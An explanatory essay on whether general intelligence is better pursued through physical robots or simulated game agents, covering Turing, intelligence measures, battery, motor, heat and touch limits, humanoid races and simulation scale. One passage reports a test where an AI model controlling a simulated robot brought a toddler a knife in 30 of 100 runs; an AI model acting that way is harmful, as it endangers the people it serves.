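# Physical Limits on Robots, Simulated Game Worlds, and the Route to General Intelligence

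## Two kinds of agent and the question between them

Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that could learn and do roughly the range of things that people can. Some researchers working towards it build robots, which use sensors and motors to perceive and act in the physical world. Others build simulated agents, programs that perceive and act only inside a computer-generated environment such as a video game. A robot has to carry its battery, support its own weight and act in real time, while a simulated agent faces these limits only if a programmer imposes them. Researchers have disagreed since the late 1940s about whether a machine can reach general intelligence without operating in the physical world. Programs that learn mainly from text are a more recent third possibility.

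### One errand, two agents

A household robot fetching a cup from another room has to find the cup in its camera images, cross the room without hitting the furniture, grip an object whose weight and slipperiness it can only estimate, and carry it back upright. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes homes as cluttered, unpredictable places where automation has struggled.

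Robots can now run errands of this sort. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to GPT Astra, a general-purpose image-and-text model. In a kitchen the system had never seen, the robot tidied up across the room and fetched medicine that was out of view when the request came, using images it had stored earlier to find it. Robots still work at the pace of the physical world. In *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, Shen and Du (2026) report that a household robot in a model apartment took a little under eight minutes to pick up bread, heat chicken in a microwave and serve the meal.

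In many games, the same task takes one button press. The character walks up to the cup, the player or program presses "pick up", and the software moves the cup from the table to a list of things the character carries. The cup can't slip, because the software doesn't simulate friction. The player or program only has to decide where to go and in what order.

Other simulated environments do include the grasp, which makes the errand difficult again. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) tests a system that controls simulated robot arms and hands. On one set of tasks, the system put a cup in a drawer and closed the drawer in 54% of 50 trials. On another set, it placed an empty cup correctly in 99% of 100 trials. Simulated environments therefore range from those with a pick-up button to those that calculate the contact between the fingers and the cup.

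An errand can also be posed purely in words. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five of Anthropic's Claude models through six everyday scenarios, once as written hypotheticals and once with the model controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the 30% rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in real homes. Still, the gap between the two formats is a reason to be careful about inferring how a model will perform in one from how it performs in the other.

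### Observation, policy, action, reward

The robot and the game character can be described in the same way. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action using its policy, a learned rule that maps observations to actions. The action changes the environment, and the agent then receives the next observation. During training, the agent also receives a number called the reward, such as 1 when the cup reaches the table and 0 until then.

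The robot's observations are camera images and joint angles, its actions are motor commands, and its environment is the room. The game character's environment is a simulator, which is software that computes how things change after each action. Programmers usually write the simulator's rules by hand, but a model that has learned to predict what happens next can also serve as the simulator.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Turing (1950) stated the principle in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, writing that events shortly before a punishment signal should become less likely to recur, and events leading up to a reward signal more likely. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a very simple reinforcement learner. It keeps a table of the actions it has tried after each observation, with statistics on the rewards that followed. When it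 meets a familiar observation, it takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%, so that it keeps discovering things.

One of their examples is a game with two coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so a learner that keeps such records learns to favour that guess without anyone explaining probability to it. If the coins are strongly biased, it learns to favour a different guess. A table like this is no use to a robot, because its camera hardly ever produces the same image twice. Current systems keep the same loop but use neural networks instead of the table.

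### Turing's choice

Turing had weighed robots against games two years earlier in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He compared the infant human brain to an unorganised machine that a teacher could educate through rewards and punishments. He wrote that one way to build a thinking machine would be to replace a man part by part, with television cameras for eyes, wheels to move on and an electronic brain. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, where it would endanger the public. Turing thought this was probably the sure way to succeed, but rejected it as too slow and impracticable.

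He proposed instead a brain with little or no body, and listed fields it could work in: games such as chess and bridge, the learning and translation of languages, cryptography and mathematics. Games and cryptography appealed to him because they need little contact with the outside world. Learning a language would be the most impressive achievement on the list, but he suspected that it depended too much on senses and movement to be feasible. Language models have since learned to converse from text, without a body, so he was too pessimistic about this.

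Turing's 1950 paper leaves the question more open. On its last page he asked which intellectual fields a machine should start with. He noted that many people would choose a very abstract activity such as chess. Others might give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right but thought "both approaches should be tried".

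The sense-organ proposal in that paper requires perception and speech, but not the wheels or hands of the roaming machine of 1948. A few pages earlier, Turing had remarked that a child machine would have no legs, so it could not go out to fill the coal scuttle, and that it might have no eyes either. This did not worry him, because he thought the example of Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind from early childhood, showed that education needs only some means of two-way communication between teacher and pupil. He did think this communication had to include more than rewards and punishments, since a pupil taught by those alone receives no more information than the number of them. A child who had to discover the text of a poem that way would end up "very sore indeed", so Turing wanted a second channel to carry instructions in some language.

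Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev (2023), in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, blame Turing for turning generations of researchers towards language and games and away from the physical world. They attribute his list of fields to the 1950 paper, but it comes from the 1948 report, and their criticism fits that report better. Their objection to the Keller example is stronger. Keller learned through her remaining senses, especially touch, so her case cannot show that language makes up for having no senses.

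### Two definitions of general intelligence

Which route leads to general intelligence depends partly on what the term means, and two definitions have shaped the discussion. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. The weights must be unequal because infinitely many environments cannot all have equal shares. Legg and Hutter give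 simpler environments more weight on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, does badly on this measure. It collects nearly all the reward available in one rather complicated environment and very little anywhere else, so it ranks below the simple learner that keeps a table of past rewards.

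No program can compute K exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a practical test from an approximation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting. The weighting matters for robots because a real kitchen takes a very long program to describe, so any one kitchen gets almost no weight compared with noughts and crosses. Responding to a similar worry, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) argue in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that complex environments far outnumber simple ones and together carry substantial weight.

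François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, locates intelligence in how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He puts the contribution of each task schematically as

$$\text{expected value of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and averages it over a chosen range of tasks, weighting each by its value. Skill is how well the system ends up performing. Generalization stands for the difficulty of the step from training to test: the share of a good solution that neither the starting system nor the simplest program that did best in training already contains. Priors are the relevant knowledge present at the start, including whatever the developers built in. Experience is the relevant and new information that arrives during training. If a fast learner masters a task in ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred, the slow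 one has all hundred steps in its denominator.

Chollet divides by preparation because developers can give a system skill at any known task with enough data or hand-written knowledge. He also rejects a single absolute scale and would measure machines over the range of tasks that humans can do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts the efficiency as one sign of intelligence.

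The definitions can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose only two games exist, with descriptions of one bit and two bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. One system, Library, starts with a finished, hand-written program for each game. The other, Learner, starts with almost nothing, plays badly at first and then improves. The numbers below are invented and are the same for both games.

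| | Library | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, early attempts included | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Legg and Hutter's sum** | **0.68** | **0.45** |
| Final skill | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Generalization | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Priors | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Chollet's ratio** | **0.02** | **0.48** |

Library scores higher on performance, and Learner scores higher on efficiency. If the example included thousands more games that Library had no program for, Learner would probably score higher on both, as the table-keeping learner does against Deep Blue. The definitions differ most on systems whose makers have prepared them for nearly everything they will encounter, and a model trained on a large part of the internet is close to being such a system.

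Neither definition requires a body. Legg and Hutter leave the agent's sensors and actuators entirely open. Chollet mentions that one could also count the time, energy and risk that learning involves, but leaves them out of his formula. A robot that learns by dropping cups uses time and energy and takes on risk. Chollet says a domestic robot that could make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen would show broad generalization, the ability to handle unforeseen situations within one wide area of activity. The robot in *HomeBody* comes near that standard using ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, which would count as priors.

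### What it means for games to be a route

People who call games a route to general intelligence may mean any of three things. The first is that games are a good test. Schaul and colleagues propose drawing games at random from a language for describing games, letting the agent practise on each one, and then scoring the agent. Games suit testing because they come with a score, run quickly and cost little, whereas physical robotics falls short on all three. The test can work even if nothing the agent learns in a game is useful outside it.

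Games may also be a source of methods. Arthur Samuel's checkers program contained what Schaul and colleagues call arguably the first reinforcement learning algorithm, and descendants of that algorithm now train systems that have nothing to do with board games. But in the same paper, they write that researchers once expected progress in chess to yield techniques for real-world problems, and that it did not.

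The most demanding claim is that games are a source of training data, so that what an agent learns while playing makes it more competent elsewhere. Games are attractive for this purpose because they can produce so much data. The version of Super Mario Bros. that researchers used for a competition around 2010 could run a couple of hundred games per second, or nearly a hundred thousand in the time the household robot spent on breakfast. That speed doesn't show whether the experience would be of any use in a kitchen.

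Evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, observe that programs mastered Go, chess, poker and a collection of Atari video games without becoming generally intelligent, and that language models then drew the field's attention away from games. This is a strong objection to using a fixed game as a test, but a much weaker one to the methods, since the algorithms may work well on other material.

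There are still three competing views of the route to general intelligence. The games view is that an agent that masters enough varied games and simulated worlds will develop abilities general enough to use elsewhere. The body view is that general intelligence develops through acting in the physical world with limited strength, energy and time, and that an agent without those limits will fail to learn something essential. The text view is that human writing contains enough knowledge of the world for a machine to start there, and that cameras and limbs can be added later.

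## What size, materials and power impose on a robot

A household robot carries its own battery, motors, frame and sensors, and usually part of its computer. Each component adds weight that the motors have to move for as long as the robot works. A stronger motor needs a larger battery, and a larger battery needs stronger legs, so a designer can rarely improve one component without changing the others.

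### How long a battery lasts

A battery's specific energy, $e$, is the energy it stores per kilogram, in watt-hours. A battery of mass $m_b$ therefore holds $e\,m_b$ watt-hours. If the rest of the robot has mass $m_0$, and the robot draws an average of $p$ watts for each kilogram of its total mass, then it draws $p(m_0 + m_b)$ watts altogether. Dividing the energy by the power gives the running time in hours:

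$$t = \frac{e\, m_b}{p\,(m_0 + m_b)}$$

Suppose a robot weighs 50 kg without its battery, draws 8 W per kilogram of total mass, and uses a battery that stores 200 Wh/kg. A 10 kg battery holds 2,000 Wh and the robot draws 480 W, so it runs for about 4.2 hours. Doubling the battery's mass doesn't double the running time, because the extra 10 kg increases the power the robot draws.

| Battery | Total mass | Power drawn | Running time | Gain from one more kilogram |
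|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 60 kg | 480 W | 4.2 hours | 20 minutes |
| 20 kg | 70 kg | 560 W | 7.1 hours | 15 minutes |
| 50 kg | 100 kg | 800 W | 12.5 hours | 7 minutes |
| 200 kg | 250 kg | 2,000 W | 20 hours | 1 minute |

The running time can never exceed $e/p$, which is 25 hours here and is how long a robot made entirely of battery would last. A robot reaches half this limit when its battery weighs as much as everything else. These figures overstate the running time with large batteries, because legs that can carry 200 kg of cells would themselves weigh more. Only a battery with more energy per kilogram, or a robot that draws less power, can raise the limit.

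By the same formula, running time is $e/p$ multiplied by the battery's share of the total mass. In practice designers keep that share small. *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024) lists four research quadrupeds from 2014 to 2018 whose batteries averaged 9% of body mass and 190 Wh/kg. At 8 W/kg, such a robot would run for a little over two hours. This agrees with *Advances in Mechatronics and Biomechanics Towards Efficient Robot Actuation* (Malzahn, Kashiri and colleagues, 2019), which puts the limit for robots without a power cable at a few hours.

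Current humanoids are in the same range. For the G1, the 35 kg robot used in *HomeBody*, Unitree lists a battery of about 0.42 kWh and a running time of about two hours, which implies an average draw of 6 W/kg. The American company Figure lists a 2.3 kWh battery and a running time of five hours for its Figure 03, which weighs about 60 kg, implying between 7 and 8 W/kg. These numbers come from the manufacturers, and a robot that climbs stairs with a load will drain its battery sooner.

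Computing draws on the same battery. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, uses between 40 and 130 W depending on its configuration. If the 60 kg robot in the example needed an extra 130 W for computing, its running time would fall from 4.2 hours to 3.3. The same extra load would cut the running time of a robot with the G1's battery and average draw from two hours to about an hour and a quarter. Computing takes a larger share of a small robot's power because a neural network needs the same amount of computation whatever the size of the body it controls. Designers can move the computation to a distant machine over a radio link, which saves power but adds delay.

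### The energy cost of covering ground

For a robot that travels, distance matters as well as hours. Engineers compare walkers, runners and vehicles by their cost of transport, the energy used to move a unit of weight a unit of distance:

$$c = \frac{P}{m\,g\,v}$$

Here $P$ is power in watts, $m$ is total mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and $v$ is speed. The units cancel, so the same scale works for a cockroach and a lorry. If the example robot draws its 8 W/kg while walking at one metre per second, its cost of transport is about 0.8.

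Multiplying the running time by the speed gives the range:

$$R = \frac{e}{c\,g}\cdot\frac{m_b}{m_0 + m_b}$$

with $e$ now in joules per kilogram (200 Wh is 720,000 J). For the example robot with its 10 kg battery, the range is 15 km. Speed no longer appears in the formula, so hurrying shortens the range only if it raises the cost of transport.

A very efficient walking robot can go much further. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) gives the record for a legged robot on one charge as 65 km, which a robot called Ranger walked in 31 hours. Ranger weighed 9.9 kg, including 2.3 kg of battery. If its cells stored 200 Wh/kg, it drew about 1.5 W/kg and had a cost of transport of roughly 0.26. Burden and colleagues put its cost of transport at half that of a walking human. But Ranger's designers built it for a smooth track, and a small rock could have made it fall.

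A robot with efficient motors can still walk inefficiently. According to *Minimally Actuated Walking*, the motors in robots such as Honda's humanoid Asimo are at least three to five times more efficient than mammalian muscle, yet the robots' cost of transport can be well over ten times a human's. Much depends on how the machine walks. A person's leg swings forward largely under its own weight, like a pendulum, whereas a motor that drives the leg through every part of the step uses energy throughout. Robotic rats are also inefficient. *Ethorobotic rats for rodent behavioral research* reports that they draw 13.4 W on average, nearly double the output of a real rat running hard, although the robots move more slowly.

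### Strength, weight and size

The strength of a robot's legs depends on their cross-sectional area, while the robot's weight depends on its volume. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a robot, each leg has four times the cross-section and can bear four times the load, but the robot weighs eight times as much, so every square centimetre of that cross-section carries twice the load. Galileo published this argument in 1638, and it explains why an elephant's legs are so much thicker for their length than a gazelle's.

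A designer of large robots can respond with thicker legs, lighter materials or a straighter stance, but thicker legs add weight. A robot shrunk to a tenth of its height has a hundredth of the strength and a thousandth of the weight, so it is ten times stronger relative to its weight. Burden and colleagues note that rhinoceros beetles can carry 30 times their body weight.

Small robots are hard to build, although the preceding argument implies they should be easy. *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* (Oke, Carter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 legged robots and found that the mass of two-legged ones grows roughly with the square of leg length, whereas geometry predicts the cube. The fit is loose for the 20 full humanoids and tight for ten simpler walkers. Two of these walkers, Mugatu and Zippy, share the same basic design. Mugatu has 15.3 cm legs and weighs 900 g. Zippy has 2.5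 cm legs and weighs 25 g, while an exact miniature of Mugatu at that size would weigh about 4 g.

Oke and colleagues suggest several reasons: computing hardware doesn't need to grow with the robot, larger motors generally perform better, and small parts are difficult to make. Zippy had no room for the sensor that Mugatu's control method required, so its builders gave it mechanical stops and a motor that switches between full power in one direction and full power in the other.

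Motors are a particular problem for small robots, because a motor's torque (turning force) can shrink faster than the torque the robot needs. In simulations of the two walkers, the torque needed to keep walking grew with mass times leg length. If mass follows the square of length, halving the robot's size cuts the torque it needs to an eighth. But in the measurements that Oke and colleagues collect from earlier work, a motor's torque falls with the third to fifth power of its size, so a motor half as big delivers at best an eighth of the torque, which only matches the reduced need, and at worst a thirty-second.

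Insect-sized robots often use piezoelectric actuators, crystals that bend under voltage, instead of motors. CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* describes one such robot, HAMR-Jr, which fits on a penny and can run as fast as a cheetah relative to its size. But it handles sideways movement and bumpy ground poorly, whereas a cockroach can cross gravel, climb walls and squeeze through cracks.

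### Motors, gears and heat

Electric motors produce plenty of power for their weight, but at high speed and low torque, while a knee needs high torque at low speed. Burden and colleagues found that muscle produces two to five times as much torque per kilogram as a motor that drives a joint directly. Gears make up the difference: a ten-to-one gearbox divides speed by ten and multiplies torque by ten, minus friction losses.

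Gears also add weight and make a joint harder to push from outside. With a ten-to-one gearbox, the motor's resistance to changes in speed is a hundred times greater at the joint, because it grows with the square of the gear ratio. When the foot hits the ground, much of the shock therefore goes through the gear teeth. Over time the teeth wear and leave a little play in the joint, so the leg no longer ends up exactly where the controller sends it. CGTN (2025) estimated that a humanoid would make about 250,000 joint movements in a single half-marathon.

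Heat usually limits a robot before strength does. A motor's torque is proportional to the current through its windings, but the heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, so twice the torque produces four times the heat. A robot standing still with bent knees does no mechanical work, yet its motors draw current and warm up. Motors can exceed their sustainable torque for a few seconds, and specification sheets often list this peak. *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) reports that robots' actuators have several times the power density of animal muscle, but that the peak output of its own motor lasts only until heat builds up faster than the motor can shed it. Overheating is a greater problem for large motors, which have less surface for each kilogram of metal.

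Overheating can affect how a robot learns to run. In August 2026 a humanoid called Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre race in Beijing with its hands held up near its face. Its engineers had planned an ordinary arm swing. In Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), one of them, Han Gang, explains that the robot settled on the posture during reinforcement learning in a simulator. Swinging the arms fast loads the shoulder joints, which heat up and use more energy, so the robot could not have kept going for the full 400 metres that way. The simulator's reward or joint limits must have penalised heavy loads in some form, though Han doesn't say how.

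Learning can improve how a robot uses its motors but can't make them stronger. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) reports that the top speed of most four-legged robots rises roughly with actuator capability, despite rapid progress in learned control. The paper proposes using the body's natural swing to reduce the torque needed to run fast.

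### Touch

A hand has to sense contact, pressure and slip to hold a cup without dropping or crushing it. Robots have sensitive enough sensors, but too few of them. According to Burden and colleagues, engineered strain gauges can detect deformations many orders of magnitude smaller than biological receptors can. But humans have roughly 200,000 touch receptors and another 50,000 that register stretch, while a robot typically has a handful of sensors.

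Adding more touch sensors to a robot hand is difficult. Each one needs power and a path for its signal through moving finger joints, and it has to sit near the surface, where every grasp rubs and squeezes it. Unlike skin, a torn sensor pad can't repair itself and needs a technician. A hard cover lasts longer but makes the sensor's readings less precise. Cameras can't fully replace touch, since the fingers hide the point of contact during a grasp. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, bases part of his case for embodied intelligence on this shortage of touch sensors.

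A robot with few sensors has less to learn from. When a cup slips, a person feels where the slip began and which way the cup moved, but a robot with one force reading per finger may record only that its grip failed.

### Delay and falls

A robot's surroundings keep changing while it decides what to do, so engineers usually divide the work among controllers that run at different speeds. A circuit at each motor corrects the current a thousand or more times a second. A learned walking policy typically sets new joint targets about 50 times a second. A large model that interprets camera images and decides where to go may need a second or more for each decision.

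Balance shows why the fast controllers can't wait for the slow one. A standing robot behaves roughly like a pole balanced on its end. If it starts to tip and nothing corrects it, the lean grows by a factor of

$$e^{\,t\sqrt{g/L}}$$

after $t$ seconds, where $L$ is the height of its centre of mass and $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718, not specific energy. With the centre of mass one metre up, a delay of a tenth of a second lets the lean grow by 37%. After a full second it would be about 23 times as large, and the robot would be on the floor. A robot whose centre of mass is only 2.5 cm up has far less time, since its lean grows sevenfold in a tenth of a second.

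Such delays come from processing images, running large neural networks and waiting for heavy limbs to respond, not from the robot's wiring. Burden and colleagues calculate that, relative to the time a limb takes to swing, signals take at least a thousand times longer to travel through nerves than through a network cable.

A fall releases energy equal to weight times the drop in height. For a 60 kg robot whose centre of mass falls by 0.9 metres, that is about 530 joules, which a wrist or a camera mount may have to absorb. The danger grows with size, so a full-sized humanoid may need repairs after a fall, while an ant can fall off a table unharmed. Doubling a robot's dimensions multiplies its weight by eight and doubles the drop, so a fall releases 16 times the energy into a body with only eight times the material.

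Most attempts in trial-and-error learning fail, so these limits make it slow and expensive on a physical robot. A hundred thousand attempts at a ten-second task would take more than eleven days of continuous running and about 67 full charges of the 10 kg battery from the example. People would also need to spend time picking the robot up, repairing it and putting the cup back on the table.

### Good parts and poor runners

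Burden and colleagues tested whether animals have better parts for running than robots do, as these limits might suggest. They use "running" broadly for any movement on legs. They judged animals better in range, agility and robustness (keeping up performance when the ground or the body changes). They then divided runners into five subsystems (power, frame, actuation, sensing and control) and compared the biological and engineered versions of each, mostly per kilogram. The table gives some of the figures from their supplement.

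| Subsystem | Measure | Animals | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Energy stored, kWh/kg | 6.7 | 0.2 (battery), 2.7 (petrol engine) |
| Power | Power delivered, kW/kg | 1.2 | 10.9 (battery) |
| Frame | Strength for density, kPa·m³/kg | 85 (bone) | 516 (carbon fibre) |
| Actuation | Peak torque, N·m/kg | 6–133 | 14–164 (motors) |
| Actuation | Power, W/kg | 50–350 | 1,000–10,000 (motors) |
| Sensing | Number of strain sensors | 100–10,000 | about 10 |
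| Control | Number of neurons | 1 million–86 billion | 10,000–1 million |

Engineered parts match or beat biological ones on most measures, but animals have more strain sensors and far more neurons. For robots, the neuron count includes only artificial networks that imitate the brain's electrical spikes, and most robots run on ordinary processors. Burden and colleagues also doubt that running needs a large brain, since some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons.

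Energy storage is the clear exception. Per kilogram, fat holds about 33 times as much useful energy as a battery by the supplement's figures, and 50 times as much according to the article. Motors make up part of the difference because they turn more than 90% of their energy into motion, while muscle fibres turn only about 30%. This reduces the supplement's 33-fold advantage to about elevenfold in work done. The supplement estimates that a 100 kg person carries 18 kg of fat, which stores about 120 kWh, compared with 2 kWh in the example robot's battery.

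How much a robot's limited range matters depends on the job. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, a later commentary on the article, Burden accepts that metabolism explains the gap in range if a runner must carry all its energy from the start, but adds that animals lose this advantage if there are petrol stations or electrical outlets along the way. A robot in a flat can recharge, so a small battery reduces its working time, but on a long mountain search the same battery could run out and end the mission.

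Burden and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to integration, meaning how the parts work together. They imagine a runner with the best component of every kind: fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, electronic wiring and an enormous neural network. They suspect that such a runner would be less agile and robust than real animals, even in a simulation where frames never break and the controller has complete information about the body and the ground.

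Robots are hard to design partly because engineers have no good measure of agility or robustness to aim for. Improving one part can make another worse, and parts can behave together in ways that nobody could predict from testing them separately. There are also too many combinations to try, since even ten design choices with ten options each allow ten billion different robots.

The argument works by elimination, and its last step is a conjecture because the simulation was not run. It also relies on measuring the right properties of each part. Peak torque per kilogram, for example, is a poor guide to how long a motor can sustain that torque before it overheats. Burden concedes that the subsystem measures evidently don't predict how well the whole machine runs. Some of the apparent failure of integration could therefore come from weaknesses in the parts that those measures don't capture. If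 integration is the whole problem, better components should help little, but if sustained output matters, much better cooling should improve a robot's performance a great deal.

### The Beijing half-marathons

On 19 April 2025, humanoid robots ran a half-marathon of 21.1 km in Beijing for the first time. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and only six of the 21 entrants finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide most of the robots throughout. Before the race, CGTN expected most teams to change batteries on the way or to replace the whole robot, which carried a time penalty.

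A year later Lightning, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Lightning averaged 7 metres per second, compared with 2.2 for the previous winner. Liu and Hu (2026), in *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids*, report that more than 45% of the robots finished, up from about 30%.

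Cooling was central to the improvement. At 7 metres per second, even a robot with a low cost of transport of 0.5 would draw 34 W/kg, about four times as much as the example robot, and its motors would have to shed heat quickly for 50 minutes. An Honor engineer told Liu and Hu that the joint motors reach a peak torque of 400 newton-metres and that a pump moves more than four litres of coolant a minute. If the coolant holds heat about as well as water, that flow carries away around 280 W for each degree it warms. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said that motors had long been good enough for short distances but that cooling was the bottleneck over long ones.

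Lightning's batteries are less fully documented. A machine-written digest on the page of Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026) says the robot has two batteries that the crew can swap without shutting it down. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) says a judge followed each robot and recorded battery changes, but doesn't say whether Lightning made any. It may not have needed to, because by the range formula, a robot with a cost of transport of 0.5 and 200 Wh/kg cells can cover 21.1 km on a battery that makes up about 14% of its mass. This is slightly less than the example robot's share, so Lightning's finishing time isn't evidence of a better battery.

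Lightning ran without a remote pilot, as did about 40% of the field. The organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, which decided the result. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026) reports that a piloted Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. The multiplier raised its time to just under 58 minutes. But the autonomous robots followed a route mapped in advance, in a lane closed to human runners, with support crews behind them. Near the end, Lightning hit a barricade and fell, and people set it back on its feet.

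Brooks called Lightning's win a "stupid publicity stunt" in Scientific American, because the robot couldn't safely run among people and had its course mapped for it. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who helped build the running robot Cassie, was less critical. He said Lightning was autonomous for that particular task, much as an early self-driving car could follow a lane, and credited the faster times to engineering and investment rather than any scientific advance.

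The race overturns part of what Burden and colleagues wrote in 2024, when they could still say that animals were faster than robots at every size. Later, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026), compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. Humanoids now outrun people on prepared surfaces, but a cheetah, which weighs about as much as a person, is still more than twice as fast as either.

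Robustness has improved too, from a low base. *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robot in the 400 metres at the same games tripped over a fallen rival, kept its balance and finished in 38.15 seconds, faster than the human record. Recovering from one stumble on a flat track is still much easier than running through mud, snow and undergrowth, where Burden and colleagues found the widest gap between animals and robots.

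The evidence on integration is mixed. Better components, in this case liquid cooling and high-torque motors, clearly helped, so integration can't have been the whole problem. But Lightning's speed also comes partly from how its parts fit together. Ding points out that the fastest robots have huge hip and knee motors, a lean upper body, and light shins and feet, which reduce the energy lost each time a foot lands.

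That build suits a racecourse better than a kitchen. The arms are just large enough to help with balance, and nothing in the race required hands. Ding concludes that hardware is no longer the limit and that engineers can now concentrate on algorithms. He may be right about running on a road, but a household robot still has few touch sensors in its fingers and a battery that lasts for only part of a working day. Fern would have been more impressed to see the robot cross an unfamiliar, crowded market without hitting anyone.

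## What a simulated agent is spared

A fall can disable a robot, but when a game character dies, the program reloads the starting position and nothing is broken. A simulated agent can also practise in thousands of copies of the same world at once, and its computing runs in a data centre, so its body doesn't have to carry the hardware.

### The arithmetic of experience

A simulator can run faster than real time, and a programmer can run many copies side by side. Every copy can use the same policy and send its results to one central learner. If $N$ copies each run at $k$ times real speed, then $d$ days of training produce

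$$Y = \frac{N\,k\,d}{365}$$

years of experience. A robot that works eight hours a day collects only $d/3$ days of experience in the same period, so the simulator collects $3Nk$ times as much. A thousand copies running at ten times real speed for 30 days produce about 820 years of experience, which would take the robot nearly 2,500 years.

OpenAI built a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. It learned by self-play, or playing against copies of itself. OpenAI (2019) reports that the system played about 45,000 years of Dota, at an average of 250 years a day. Matching that rate would take about 274,000 robots, each working eight hours a day.

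Almost all of this came from running many games at once rather than from running them quickly. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they ran the games at about half real speed because this let them run slightly more than twice as many at once. At that speed, 250 years a day requires about 180,000 simultaneous games, close to the 172,800 CPUs the project used at its peak.

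When experience is this easy to generate, a learner can waste it. In smaller tests, Berner and colleagues found that their system learned well when it used each piece of experience about once and then discarded it. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and about eight times could prevent the system from ever playing competently. A robot that needs a minute for each attempt requires a method that learns much more from it. OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of experience its methods need "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

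### Resets, exact information and a score

Resetting a simulation avoids repairs and also saves time. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The agents played 132.3 million rounds in 34 hours before they reached the fourth of six stages of strategy. That is more than a thousand rounds a second, each starting with a fresh arrangement of objects. If physical robots took one minute to play each round and put everything back, they would need about 755 years to play as many rounds, working eight hours a day.

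The simulator can also give the agent exact measurements, which a household robot does not get. At each step OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers giving the health, position and other properties of everything its team could see. These numbers were free of error, though they left out enemies that were out of sight. A human player has to read the same facts off a screen and click on units to see some of them. Berner and colleagues write that drawing the picture for every training game would have multiplied the computing they needed.

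Games also track quantities that can be used as rewards. OpenAI Five was rewarded for winning, but also for gold collected, enemies killed and other quantities that the game already counts. A simpler one-against-one version learned about ten times more slowly when it was rewarded only for winning or losing (OpenAI, 2018). A kitchen has no such counts, so a roboticist who wants to reward partial progress on a task with a cup has to build a way to measure it.

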